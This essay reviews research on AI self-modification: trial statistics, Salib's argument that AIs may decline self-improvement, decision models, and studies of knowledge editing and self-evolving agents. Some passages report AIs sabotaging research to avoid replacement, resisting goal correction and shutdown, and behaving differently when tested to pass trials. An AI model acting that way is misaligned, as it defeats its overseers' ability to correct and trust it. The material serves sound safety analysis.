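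Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary machine learning. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one trained model passes its results to others, including a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. They found that improving one model can make the models that depend on it perform worse, even after engineers retrain them. An AI that tests a new part only in isolation could therefore approve it and still end up with a worse system, so it has to test the complete copy.

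The critics' more serious example is a change that also removes the disappointment that would have led the AI to undo it. Suppose the bakery assistant considers a new planner that gives priority to large orders. It suspects that small shops might suffer, but thinks the planner is safe to try because it would be unhappy with that result and switch back. It doesn't realise that the change will also make it care less about small shops. Their deliveries become late, and the changed assistant sees nothing to put right. The original assistant made the mistake of an ignorant agent by assuming that its future self would react as its present self does.

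Testing the changed copy in a sandbox partly solves this problem, because the original assistant evaluates the copy and still gives weight to small shops. But the trial has to last long enough for the harm to appear, and the original has to check the small shops' deliveries. It also has to identify this change as one that needs a trial.

Both sides agreed that they differ on whether an AI would recognise the dangers of changing itself. Supporters expect a general reasoner to work out how a change to itself might compromise its later judgement, and to take precautions. Critics suspect that reasoning correctly about self-modification takes a complicated theory, and that an AI may gain the ability to change itself before it realises it needs one. It might then make changes that each seem worthwhile, without realising that its standard for accepting them will eventually allow a disastrous one.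 Supporters object that this assumes an AI much less sensible than a human.

The two sides also had different systems in mind. Critics pictured researchers adding a routine that lets an AI rewrite itself. Supporters also doubted that design, because they expected the routine's rules to be either too loose to be safe or too strict to permit any self-modification. They were defending an AI that takes up self-modification as one task among many and understands what it is doing. The research systems of 2026 mostly resemble what the critics pictured, because people write the routine that proposes, tests and installs changes. *Hyperagents* shows that such rules can permit substantial self-modification while preventing the system from changing its evaluator. But the system's safety comes from that fixed evaluator, so the paper provides little evidence about whether an AI would be careful if it were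 free to change everything.

Supporters also concede that part of an AI might learn to pursue its own aim, doing its assigned task well to gain influence until it has enough to act on that aim. Such a part would pass a trial because it behaves differently there. Supporters consider this worry reasonable but doubt that demanding proof would remove it, and they would rather researchers worked on it directly.

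### What testing costs

A careful AI also needs enough time and computing power to run its tests. Chess programs show how much testing a small improvement can require, because their developers can measure strength by playing two versions against each other. A new version that is 1 per cent better might win 5,050 games out of 10,000 and lose 4,950. To confirm an improvement that small, a developer needs more than 10,000 games, which take about a day on a home computer.

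This result is weak evidence that the new version is better. If the two versions were equally strong and no game ended in a draw, the number of wins would vary by chance around 5,000 with a standard error of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The new version's 5,050 wins are only one standard error above an even score, and an equally strong version would do at least that well about one time in six. Over 40,000 games, the same winning rate gives 20,200 wins, 200 above an even score. The standard error is then 100, so the difference is two standard errors, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a version that truly wins 50.5% of its games would reach that threshold in only about half of such 40,000-game tests. Reaching it nine times in ten would take about 108,000 games, or eleven days of play.

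The number of trials needed to confirm an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many trials. If each trial were a one-hour programming task, 40,000 trials would keep one copy of an AI busy for more than four and a half years. A thousand copies could finish in 40 hours, so supporters are right that running copies helps a great deal, but someone still has to pay for the computing. An AI that has outgrown the existing tests also needs new tasks of known difficulty, or has to measure itself against its own copies.

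Many current systems save money by testing changes repeatedly on the same small set of problems and keeping any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) examined this practice in small language models with up to 3 billion parameters, which revised their own prompts and tested each revision on 40 problems. It then checked the accepted changes on 120 problems that had not been used to choose them. When no large improvement was available, the systems still accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run because of lucky scores, and 72–100% of these brought no improvement on the new problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

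ZayxShawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The system runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of what it has on the new version for each remaining problem. If only the new version is right, the money grows by half, and if only the old one is right, it shrinks by half. The system accepts the change if the money reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

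With this rule, the systems accepted almost no useless changes. When ZayxShawn gave them a prompt with one harmful instruction, they removed it and accepted no other changes, using about 18% fewer test runs than systems that kept every change that raised the score. But the rule can miss smaller gains. When the harmful instruction was milder, the systems gained 14 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 18 for those that kept every change that raised the score. The 5% limit also applies to each change separately, so an AI that tries a thousand useless changes may accept up to 50 on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead spreads a single allowance for errors over an unlimited series of changes, as the statistical Gödel machine does. It also corrects for how an accepted change can alter the conditions under which the system is judged.

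An AI that compares each new version of itself only with the last can miss a large loss, even if each comparison is reliable. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows how small permitted losses add up. Suppose a system handles two kinds of task and accepts a change if its average score rises by at least 0.005 and neither score falls by more than 0.02. It starts with scores of 0.90 and 0.30, and each change takes 0.02 from the first and adds 0.03 to the second. After twenty changes, the scores are 0.50 and 0.90. Every change has passed and the average has risen from 0.60 to 0.70, but the score on the first kind of task has fallen by almost half.

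Also comparing every new version with the original would stop the decline after one change, because the second would bring the total loss to 0.04. Hamm and Zhang tried the idea on language models that edited their own prompts. Without a fixed standard for each kind of task, the system lost its ability at one kind at some point in 13 of 30 runs, while its average score rose. When either the starting scores or the best scores so far set the standard, this happened in none of 30 runs. A single check at the end would have missed the losses because none were visible in the final version, but users would have met them along the way. This protection requires more test data and leads the system to accept fewer changes. *SAGE* (2026) combines a test for real improvement with a limit on how many tasks may get worse, and suggests stricter rules where results are noisy.

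All these methods measure changes in how often a system succeeds, and rare faults barely affect that. If a fault occurs once in a million runs, an AI needs about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the chess developer's pace, that takes 300 days. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures in the next million runs. If a change doubles the rate of a fault from one in a million to two in a million, the AI needs about 12 million runs of each version for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

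An AI can find faults much more effectively if it knows where to look. The bakery assistant's faulty updater passed its trial because every trial file had its size listed. A single file without a size would have exposed the fault, whereas adding a million more files with sizes would not have helped. But someone has to think of testing such a file, and supporters of proof doubt that any reviewer will think of every case.

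Supporters of testing accept that it may miss some faults. They expect an AI to keep correcting faults while it runs, and they want the people it serves to be able to correct it too. This works well for a rare fault in the bakery's planner, which might cause a few late deliveries before the assistant restores the old planner. But if a rare fault is in the evaluator or the updater, the first failure may leave the assistant unable or unwilling to use its archive of earlier versions. An AI that relies on testing should therefore accept most changes to its planner on fairly light evidence and spend most of its trials on the parts it needs to undo a change.

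## The view that the danger will keep AIs from changing themselves

An AI that can neither prove a change safe nor test it well enough could also leave itself unchanged. The law professor Peter Salib expects many capable AIs to do so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues against the common assumption that an AI will improve itself as soon as it can because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Omohundro makes this assumption, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

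### Why an AI might fear a better version of itself

People who fear highly capable AI usually give three reasons. An AI can be very capable and still have bad goals. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. And nobody knows how to align such an AI reliably, meaning to give it the goals its maker intends. Salib points out that none of this depends on the maker being human. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts taking apart the computers that its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when it tries to intervene. (Salib uses "fear" as shorthand. He means that an AI pursuing a goal will act as if it feared whatever threatens that goal.)

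An AI seems to have one advantage over human makers because it can copy its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. But if the formula rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same formula would compete with it. Salib expects most objective functions to work this way, since an AI would learn little from a reward for every paperclip made anywhere in the world. The AI could avoid this competition by having a single function score both versions together, or by retraining itself in place.

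Salib thinks this fails too, because the AI may not care about its objective function. Training rewards any behaviour that tends to go with the intended result, and an AI may learn to pursue that behaviour for its own sake. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, where there were always more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. Similarly, an AI rewarded for clips that it bends from metal may come to value bending. If it retrains itself to make more clips, it may find that casting them is faster and come to value casting instead. The retraining would be a success by the objective function, but a disaster to the AI that valued bending. Salib notes that the retrained AI would not want to undo the change.

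To pass on its real goals, the AI would have to find them among billions of weights, which people can't yet do either. Salib limits this point to current machine learning methods. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might one day design an AI that is much easier to understand, which would remove the obstacle.

### Six orders in which the abilities could arrive

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back depends on when it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version with its current goals.

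| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
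| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

These ratings describe the danger to people, but the AI's own goals are at risk in different cases. An AI that learns to align its successors before it can build them may be very dangerous to people, but it can keep its goals. An AI is most likely to lose its goals if it can improve itself before it gains the other abilities, because it then makes changes that it can neither recognise as dangerous nor make safe.

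Salib thinks AIs will be able to see the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves or solve alignment, because seeing the risk is the easiest of the three. An AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it has to understand this and also do machine-learning research beyond the current state of the art. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than one with the right goals. Human experience fits this order. Most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, a small number can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

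He adds that most of the alarming orders would be less alarming if they were likely. If AIs regularly solved alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should be able to solve alignment soon.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence the decision. AI has advanced a great deal since he first posted the paper in May 2023, but this doesn't test his prediction, because developers decide when to train a new model, and they use their existing models to help.

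The weakest step is the claim that an AI must understand its own goals before it can improve itself. Eurisko had no such understanding, and today's research systems change themselves by following routines that people wrote. Salib excludes tool-like systems because they don't improve themselves to pursue goals they know they have, but these systems can still lose abilities, change their goals or break down.

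An AI may change itself even if it recognizes the danger. In 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies went on building more capable AI.

### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a narrower conclusion. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018, published in *AI & Society* in 2026) models an economy in which any agent can take everything a weaker agent owns. In this economy, an agent that switches on an AI will lose its resources if the AI has different interests, becomes stronger than the agent, and wants more than the agent and all weaker agents own together.

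Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. If a paper-clip AI switched on such a specialist, it would lose its resources and make no more clips, so it never does. It will still switch on a research AI to find better ways of making clips, because the research AI doesn't gain power and the paper-clip AI can withhold resources from it.

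The paper-clip AI might try to give the specialist a safer goal, such as gathering resources, handing them over and then switching itself off. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist would stay on if it saw any chance that the paper-clip AI would need it again, and would keep gathering power if it saw any chance of needing more.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans acknowledges that an AI might gain power by changing itself while keeping its original goals. It would have no separate specialist to fear, and people would again have reason to fear the AI. Salib rejects the assumption that self-improvement requires separate specialists, and his argument also covers an AI that retrains itself in place.

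### When declining is the better choice

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short essay with an argument like Salib's, concludes that an AI shouldn't improve itself unless it can guarantee that the result will share its goals. But an AI that takes risks in everything else has no reason to demand a guarantee here. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, instead weigh the danger against the gain. They consider an AI that is trying to take over the world, but their condition works for any goal. The AI declines a change if

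p₁ > p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is its chance of reaching the goal without the change, p₂ is its chance once it has changed successfully, and p₃ is the chance that it survives the change. Turchin and Denkenberger define p₃ as the chance that the AI doesn't destroy itself. It should also require that the AI's goals stay the same, because an AI with new goals will no longer pursue the old one.

Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of success as it is and would have a 0.8 chance if it survived a change to itself. It should decline the change if its chance of surviving is below 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The table shows this case with two chances of survival, then three variations.

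| Situation | Value of staying the same | Value of changing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Declines |
| Chance of survival 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | Changes |
| Survival 0.3, and a threat of shutdown cuts the chance of success without the change to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Changes |
| Survival 0.3, and the AI can undo half of all failed changes | 0.30 | 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.345 | Changes |
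| Survival 0.5, and a failed change creates an opponent, which the AI counts as −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 | Either |

All these values depend on the AI's own estimates. If the true chance of survival is 0.3 but the AI believes it is 0.5, the AI will go ahead. It will also go ahead if it wrongly believes it can undo half its failures. The danger therefore deters only an AI that judges it reasonably well, and a faulty evaluator could make a dangerous change look safe.

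Turchin and Denkenberger base their prediction about how AIs will change themselves in large part on the threat of shutdown. They distinguish gradual change, which they call evolution, from radical change, which they call revolution. In evolution, an AI learns, obtains more computing power, upgrades modules and writes new subroutines, mostly in its outlying parts. In revolution, it alters its architecture, its goals or its main method of thinking, and has to restart or hand over to a new program.

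Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI to prefer gradual changes and to attempt radical ones only if it is at risk of termination. They think young AIs will face the most pressure, from their makers and from other AIs, and that many will fail in the attempt. But an AI with very little time may have to postpone radical changes, because they take time to prepare and test. They base these predictions on reasoning about incentives and offer no observations of AIs making such choices.

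### Pressure from developers and rivals

An AI's reluctance to change itself gives it little protection if its developers can retrain it, replace its code or order it to build a successor. Salib accepts that people may keep making AI more capable without any AI's consent. He suggests that AIs might then sabotage the research by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. They would have a further motive because people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. Salib sees a possible benefit in such sabotage, because it might stop people from building an AI that destroys them. But an AI that resists every change to its goals would also resist developers' attempts to correct faulty goals.

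Rivals can also push an AI into a change that it would otherwise decline. Suppose two AIs each have a 0.3 chance of success if neither changes itself. An AI that changes itself has a 0.24 chance whatever the other does. One that stays the same while its rival changes has a 0.1 chance. Both do best if neither changes, but if one expects the other to change, it should change too, because 0.24 is better than 0.1. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be one.

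Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do because they could show each other their code, identical copies could predict each other's choices, and there would be few AIs at first. But showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, and Salib himself argues that an AI's goals are hidden in its weights. The number of AIs would also grow as people built more. And an AI that doesn't care whether its goals stay the same has no reason to avoid changing itself, so his argument may not cover the AIs that change themselves most.

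### Safer improvements and smaller steps

Some improvements barely affect an AI's goals. The clearest case is faster hardware, which runs the same weights and code more quickly. Salib considers this a limited and fairly safe kind of self-improvement. He adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. An AI that rented more computers wouldn't need a factory, though. Salib also says that great speed might itself change the AI's priorities. A human mind running thousands of times faster than its surroundings would probably come to want different things.

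Turchin and Denkenberger guess that even an AI confined by its makers could improve its performance 10 to 1,000 times by combining changes that need few resources and carry little risk. They have no data for this figure, but if it's roughly right, an AI could avoid every radical change and still become far more capable.

An AI may also be able to improve through many small changes instead of one large, dangerous one. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor, not a vastly more capable one, and that more capable AIs can put more work into checking. For example, many copies of an AI that can handle twelve-month research tasks could together assess an AI attempting a twenty-four-month task.

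Commenters on the essay object that it assumes people can make the first AI trustworthy. That assumption matters for human safety, but not for an AI that wants to preserve its own goals, because it already has them. The commenters also object that as the work becomes more complicated, it gets harder to tell whether a change makes an AI more reliable or only better at evading checks. An AI checking its successor would have the same difficulty, especially if it couldn't state its own goals exactly.

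Small steps can make a risky series of changes worthwhile without making it safe. Suppose the AI with a 0.3 chance of success can raise it to 0.8 in fifty steps of 0.01, and survives each step with probability 0.99. Allowing for that risk, the first step raises its chance of success from 0.30 to 0.31 × 0.99 = 0.307, and the last raises it from 0.79 to 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792. The chance of surviving all fifty steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the AI's overall chance of success at the start is about 0.8 × 0.605 = 0.48. The AI has good reason to take every step, but the full series still carries a chance of about 40% that it will break down or end up with different goals.

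### Do present models hesitate?

An early evaluation, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), tested whether models could change themselves. It gave them tasks that they could complete only by first editing a settings file, for example to raise the number of messages they could send. The hardest version gave the fewest hints, and an unsuitable edit would shut the agent down irreversibly. A file in the same environment explained which settings were safe. No model of the time passed the hardest level, even with ten attempts. Fronsdal and Lindner attribute the failures mainly to the models not working out what to do, so the results don't measure caution.

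More recent models sometimes stop changing themselves. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write and revise their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. A model could try each draft in test conversations, adopt it or declare that it had finished. In each run, Stroganov told the model to do whatever it liked, to make itself happier or to make itself better. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in all.

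Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11%. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run beyond the usual limit of 20 rounds, and it reached 101 versions. Grok-4 stopped when instructed to choose freely or to aim for happiness, but not when instructed to improve. Stopping depended more on the model than on the instruction.

This only weakly supports Salib, because the models seem to have stopped when they expected no further gain. Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rounds, saying that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". An edit to a prompt is also easy to reverse, so it is much less risky than an AI retraining its only set of weights.

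Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, come closer to testing reluctance. They trained versions of five open models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or values. They then asked each version to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to end or replace one of the five things without affecting performance.

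Models that identified with their weights rejected the replacement of those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Models that identified with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often. Models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else, including their goal. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, those that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

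Salib expects an AI to protect its goals whatever it regards as itself, but these models' resistance depended heavily on what they had learned to call "I". The choices were hypothetical, and none of the proposals offered a gain in performance, so the experiment doesn't show how large a gain would outweigh a model's reluctance. But if 1,200 short dialogues can raise or lower resistance this much, developers who want an AI to change itself can probably train most of its reluctance away.

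## Does a change to one part damage other abilities?

Changing itself is safer for an AI if the change affects only the intended part, because the AI can still rely on its evaluator and updater if the change turns out badly. A language model uses the same weights for planning, judging and repairing, so a change can also affect abilities that seem unrelated to it.

### Why a small change can spread

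A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of weights. In most models, every weight in a table takes part in the calculation for every piece of text, whether the subject is geography or grammar. The model treats subjects differently only because they produce different lists.

A single table of weights, W, is enough to show the problem. Call the list that stands for one fact its key, k. The layer's output for that fact is then Wk. To change this output by r, an editor can add

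ΔW = r kᵀ / (k · k)

to the weights. For another fact with key k′, the output then shifts by r × (k · k′) / (k · k), where k · k′ measures how far the two keys overlap. If they don't overlap, the other fact stays as it was. If the keys are equally long and overlap by 5%, the other fact receives 5% of the change. Some overlap is unavoidable, because at most d keys of d numbers can all be free of it, and a model knows far more facts than that.

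A single leak of 5% is harmless, but leaks add up over many edits. After 1,000 edits that each leak 5%, the total is about 1.6 times the size of one deliberate edit if the leaks point in random directions (0.05 × √1,000), and 50 times if they all point the same way (0.05 × 1,000).

Experiments on real models have also found this kind of sharing. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2025 study of the neurons that models use for particular kinds of fact. The study found that many neurons served several kinds of fact, and that switching off the neurons for one kind could affect another.

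### Removing a single weight

In the most extreme case, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in the model Llama-7B to zero (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). The model then wrote gibberish, and its average score on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its score on predicting the last word of a passage fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. When they instead set 7,000 other very large weights to zero, the average fell by less than one point.

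This "super weight" sits in an early layer, where it turns one number in the list into an enormous one that later layers carry forward unchanged. This number helps lower the probability of common words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous number by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Yu and colleagues found no more than six such weights in any model they examined.

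Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models. In five, they removed super weights at published locations, and the models became thousands of times worse at predicting text or collapsed in a similar way. In the other five, they removed the weights with the largest values and saw no effect. Those five may still have super weights, since size alone doesn't identify them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a related weakness in models that send each word through only a few of their many "experts", or sub-networks. These models depend heavily on a very small number of experts.

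Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve a model by training only its most important weights. Before this training, OLMo-1B answered 60.7% of four-option science questions correctly. Training the 100 highest-ranked weights reduced this to 25.3%, about the level of guessing, and training the top 8,192 was no better. But training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised the score to 64.2%, and a coordinated update across whole tables raised it to 68.7%. An AI that tried to improve itself by training only its most important weights could therefore do worse than one that chose weights at random.

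An AI that made such a change to itself while running would start writing gibberish, whereas one that first tested the change on a copy would reject it after reading one sentence of the copy's output.

### Editing facts one after another

Developers can correct a single fact in a model, such as the name of a country's president, without retraining it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual method. The editor first finds the layers that do most to produce the fact. It then runs a sentence about the subject through the model and records the key at the subject's last word. Next, it searches for an output value that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it calculates the change Δ to the weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

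λ₁ ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂ ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K and V contain the new keys and the values they should produce, while K₀ and V₀ contain the existing keys and values that the editor wants to preserve. The first term measures how far the edits miss their targets, and the second measures how much they disturb existing knowledge. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on LLaMA3-8B, calculating all the edits together still worked with 10,000 edits. When the edits arrived one at a time, two established methods had failed by the 2,000th. MEMIT, which ignores earlier edits, failed sooner than AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve them. With both methods, the edits stopped adding the new facts to the model, which also lost the ability to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative.

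Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to growth in the weights. If each edit is calculated without regard to the earlier ones, the worst-case growth is proportional to the number of edits. If the calculation preserves the earlier edits, the worst case grows only with the logarithm of that number, so after 10,000 edits it is about ten times what it was after the first (1 + ln 10,000 ≈ 10.2). With their own method, the worst case doesn't rise with the number of edits. The method keeps a running total of the earlier keys and calculates each new edit against the original weights, so after every edit the model has the same weights as if all the edits so far had been calculated together. This exact match is guaranteed for edits to one layer, or to several layers if each is calculated independently. An AI that edited itself this way would have to keep an intact copy of its original weights.

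On Qwen3-8B, edits made with the new method succeeded 98.8% of the time after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same range, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was much worse, at 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On a second set of facts, this score stayed at about 38%. These figures start at 1,000 edits, so they don't measure the harm done by the first 1,000.

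Other recent methods extend the number of edits a model can take. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general abilities depend heavily on the few directions that a table of weights amplifies most, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Protecting these directions largely preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

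A method that preserves a model's abilities under one kind of edit may not do so under another. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), a method called MOSE preserved LLaMA3-8B's general abilities through 500 rounds of short factual edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on Qwen2.5-7B with free-form text, and the model's scores on three language tests fell to nearly zero by the 500th edit. With two other methods, AnyEdit and RECT, the scores fell that low after 100 edits. ManiEdit's own method kept all three scores within 1–2% of the original. The two papers tested MOSE on different models, so the type of edit may not explain the whole difference.

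### Losing judgement while keeping the score

A model can also lose an ability and still pass the usual tests. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B using gentle settings of LoRA. This common method trains small add-on tables and leaves the original weights in place. The model's MMLU score was 62.75% both before and after the edits.

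Anand then asked about facts that the edits hadn't touched. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it with a genuine update, or contradicted it with a false claim. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the edits raised its error rate from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Even random damage that cut the MMLU score to 37.25% harmed this kind of judgement less than the gentle edits did.

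In a more realistic test, the model answered questions using a search system that returned one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the edits. The edits also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so checking that would have given some warning. But an AI that used MMLU to decide whether to keep these edits would have kept them all, and would then have been worse at weighing the evidence about its next change.

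The harm also depends on details that an AI could easily overlook. When Anand changed the order of the same 1,000 edits to another model, Mistral-7B, the harm varied more than threefold. Three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though the edited facts still passed every check.

### Models that write their own training data

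People chose the facts in those editing experiments. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which lets a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a training procedure updates the model's weights on both. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. SEAL rewards the model for lists that led to good answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

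Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding implications that the model wrote before SEAL's training raised it to 39.7%. With implications it wrote after SEAL's training, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with implications from the much stronger GPT-4.1.

Those tests used a fresh copy of the model for each passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied the updates one after another to the same model, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse completely. They hadn't rewarded the model for remembering what it had learned earlier.

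In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses over a series of 100 passages. They compared SEAL with their own method, in which the model chooses up to ten of its 28 layers for each update. During training, their method tries ten selections of layers per passage. The reward for each is its accuracy on the new passage minus any loss on earlier ones.

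| Method | Accuracy on each passage right after its update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Choosing layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Choosing layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Even immediately after a SEAL update, the model did worse on the passage it had just been trained on than a model that had never been updated. The earlier updates must therefore have damaged its ability to learn or to answer, as well as making it forget. Wang and colleagues ran SEAL as a competitor to their own method, and gentler settings might have reduced the damage.

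The penalty for forgetting helped, but the model still answered fewer questions about earlier passages correctly than if it had never studied them. Choosing which layers to update contributed little to retention, since always updating the last ten preserved 20.1%. *STABLE* (2025) gives SEAL a gate that rejects or scales down edits that would cause too much forgetting.

### Agents that keep the same weights

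An agent with fixed weights avoids this kind of damage, but it can still lose abilities when it rewrites the material around the model. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, 2026) studied changes to four parts of an agent: its workflow (the sequence of steps and their prompts), its skill library, its memory and, for comparison, its weights. In each case, the agent adapted to one set of tasks and then to another, and the researchers tested how well it could still do the first.

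They also tested a remedy, which they call Capability-Preserving Evolution. An ordinary self-evolving agent looks for the change that does best on the new tasks. Theirs minimises

loss on the new tasks + λ × disturbance to what the old tasks rely on

where a larger λ gives more weight to preservation. What counts as disturbance depends on the part. For a workflow, they remind the model that rewrites it of the original's main aims, output rules and ways of avoiding failure. For skills and memories, they merge similar entries or protect those with a good record. For weights, they penalise movement in the ones that mattered most to earlier tasks.

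The table gives average scores after the agents had adapted to the new tasks. Each row averages two language models.

| Part that changed | Tasks in the test | Ordinary self-evolution | With preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple customer-service tasks, after adapting to complex ones | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| Skills | Algebra, geometry and number theory, learned in that order | 72.6% | 74.1% |
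| Weights | Anatomy, biochemistry and dentistry, learned in that order | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Memory | Earlier mathematics topics, after adapting to new ones | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The columns compare two ways of changing the agent, so the difference between them isn't the amount the agent lost. For memory, Yu and colleagues also give the average before the new tasks, 83.9%, so ordinary changes to the memory lowered it by 2.3 percentage points. Preservation avoided most of that loss. For skills and weights, they plot a decline in performance on the first subject as the agent learned the later ones.

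The workflow result is the most striking, but it rests on the fewest tasks. There were 68 simple tasks, for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The percentages for GPT-5.1 correspond to 27 successes for the ordinary agent and 35 for the one with preservation. Chance could explain part of that difference. The preserved workflow also scored higher on the complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9%), so protecting old abilities didn't harm new ones.

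Yu and colleagues explain how a series of reasonable repairs can make a workflow worse. When a complex task fails because one step passes on a badly formed result, the agent adds a check. After several failures, the workflow has checks throughout. They start to reject valid but slightly unusual actions, and the agent gives up on simple tasks it used to finish. The drop in performance isn't necessarily permanent. Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code, recovered from such drops.

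For small changes, Yu and colleagues also derive how much an update harms the old tasks:

increase in loss on old tasks ≈ ½ η² gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the step, g is its direction, which is set by the new task, and H describes how sharply the old tasks' loss rises in each direction. Doubling the step quadruples the harm to the old tasks, but a step does almost no harm if it goes only in directions that barely affect their loss. The derivation assumes that the agent was already at its best on the old tasks and that its loss varies smoothly. That can hold for weights, but the agent's other parts, such as skills, can't be changed in very small steps, so for them the formula is only an analogy.

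### How a growing skill library makes an agent worse

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures, such as a method for solving a type of equation. The agent looks up the entries that seem most relevant to its task and adds them to the model's prompt. Adding an entry could do harm even though it doesn't alter the others.

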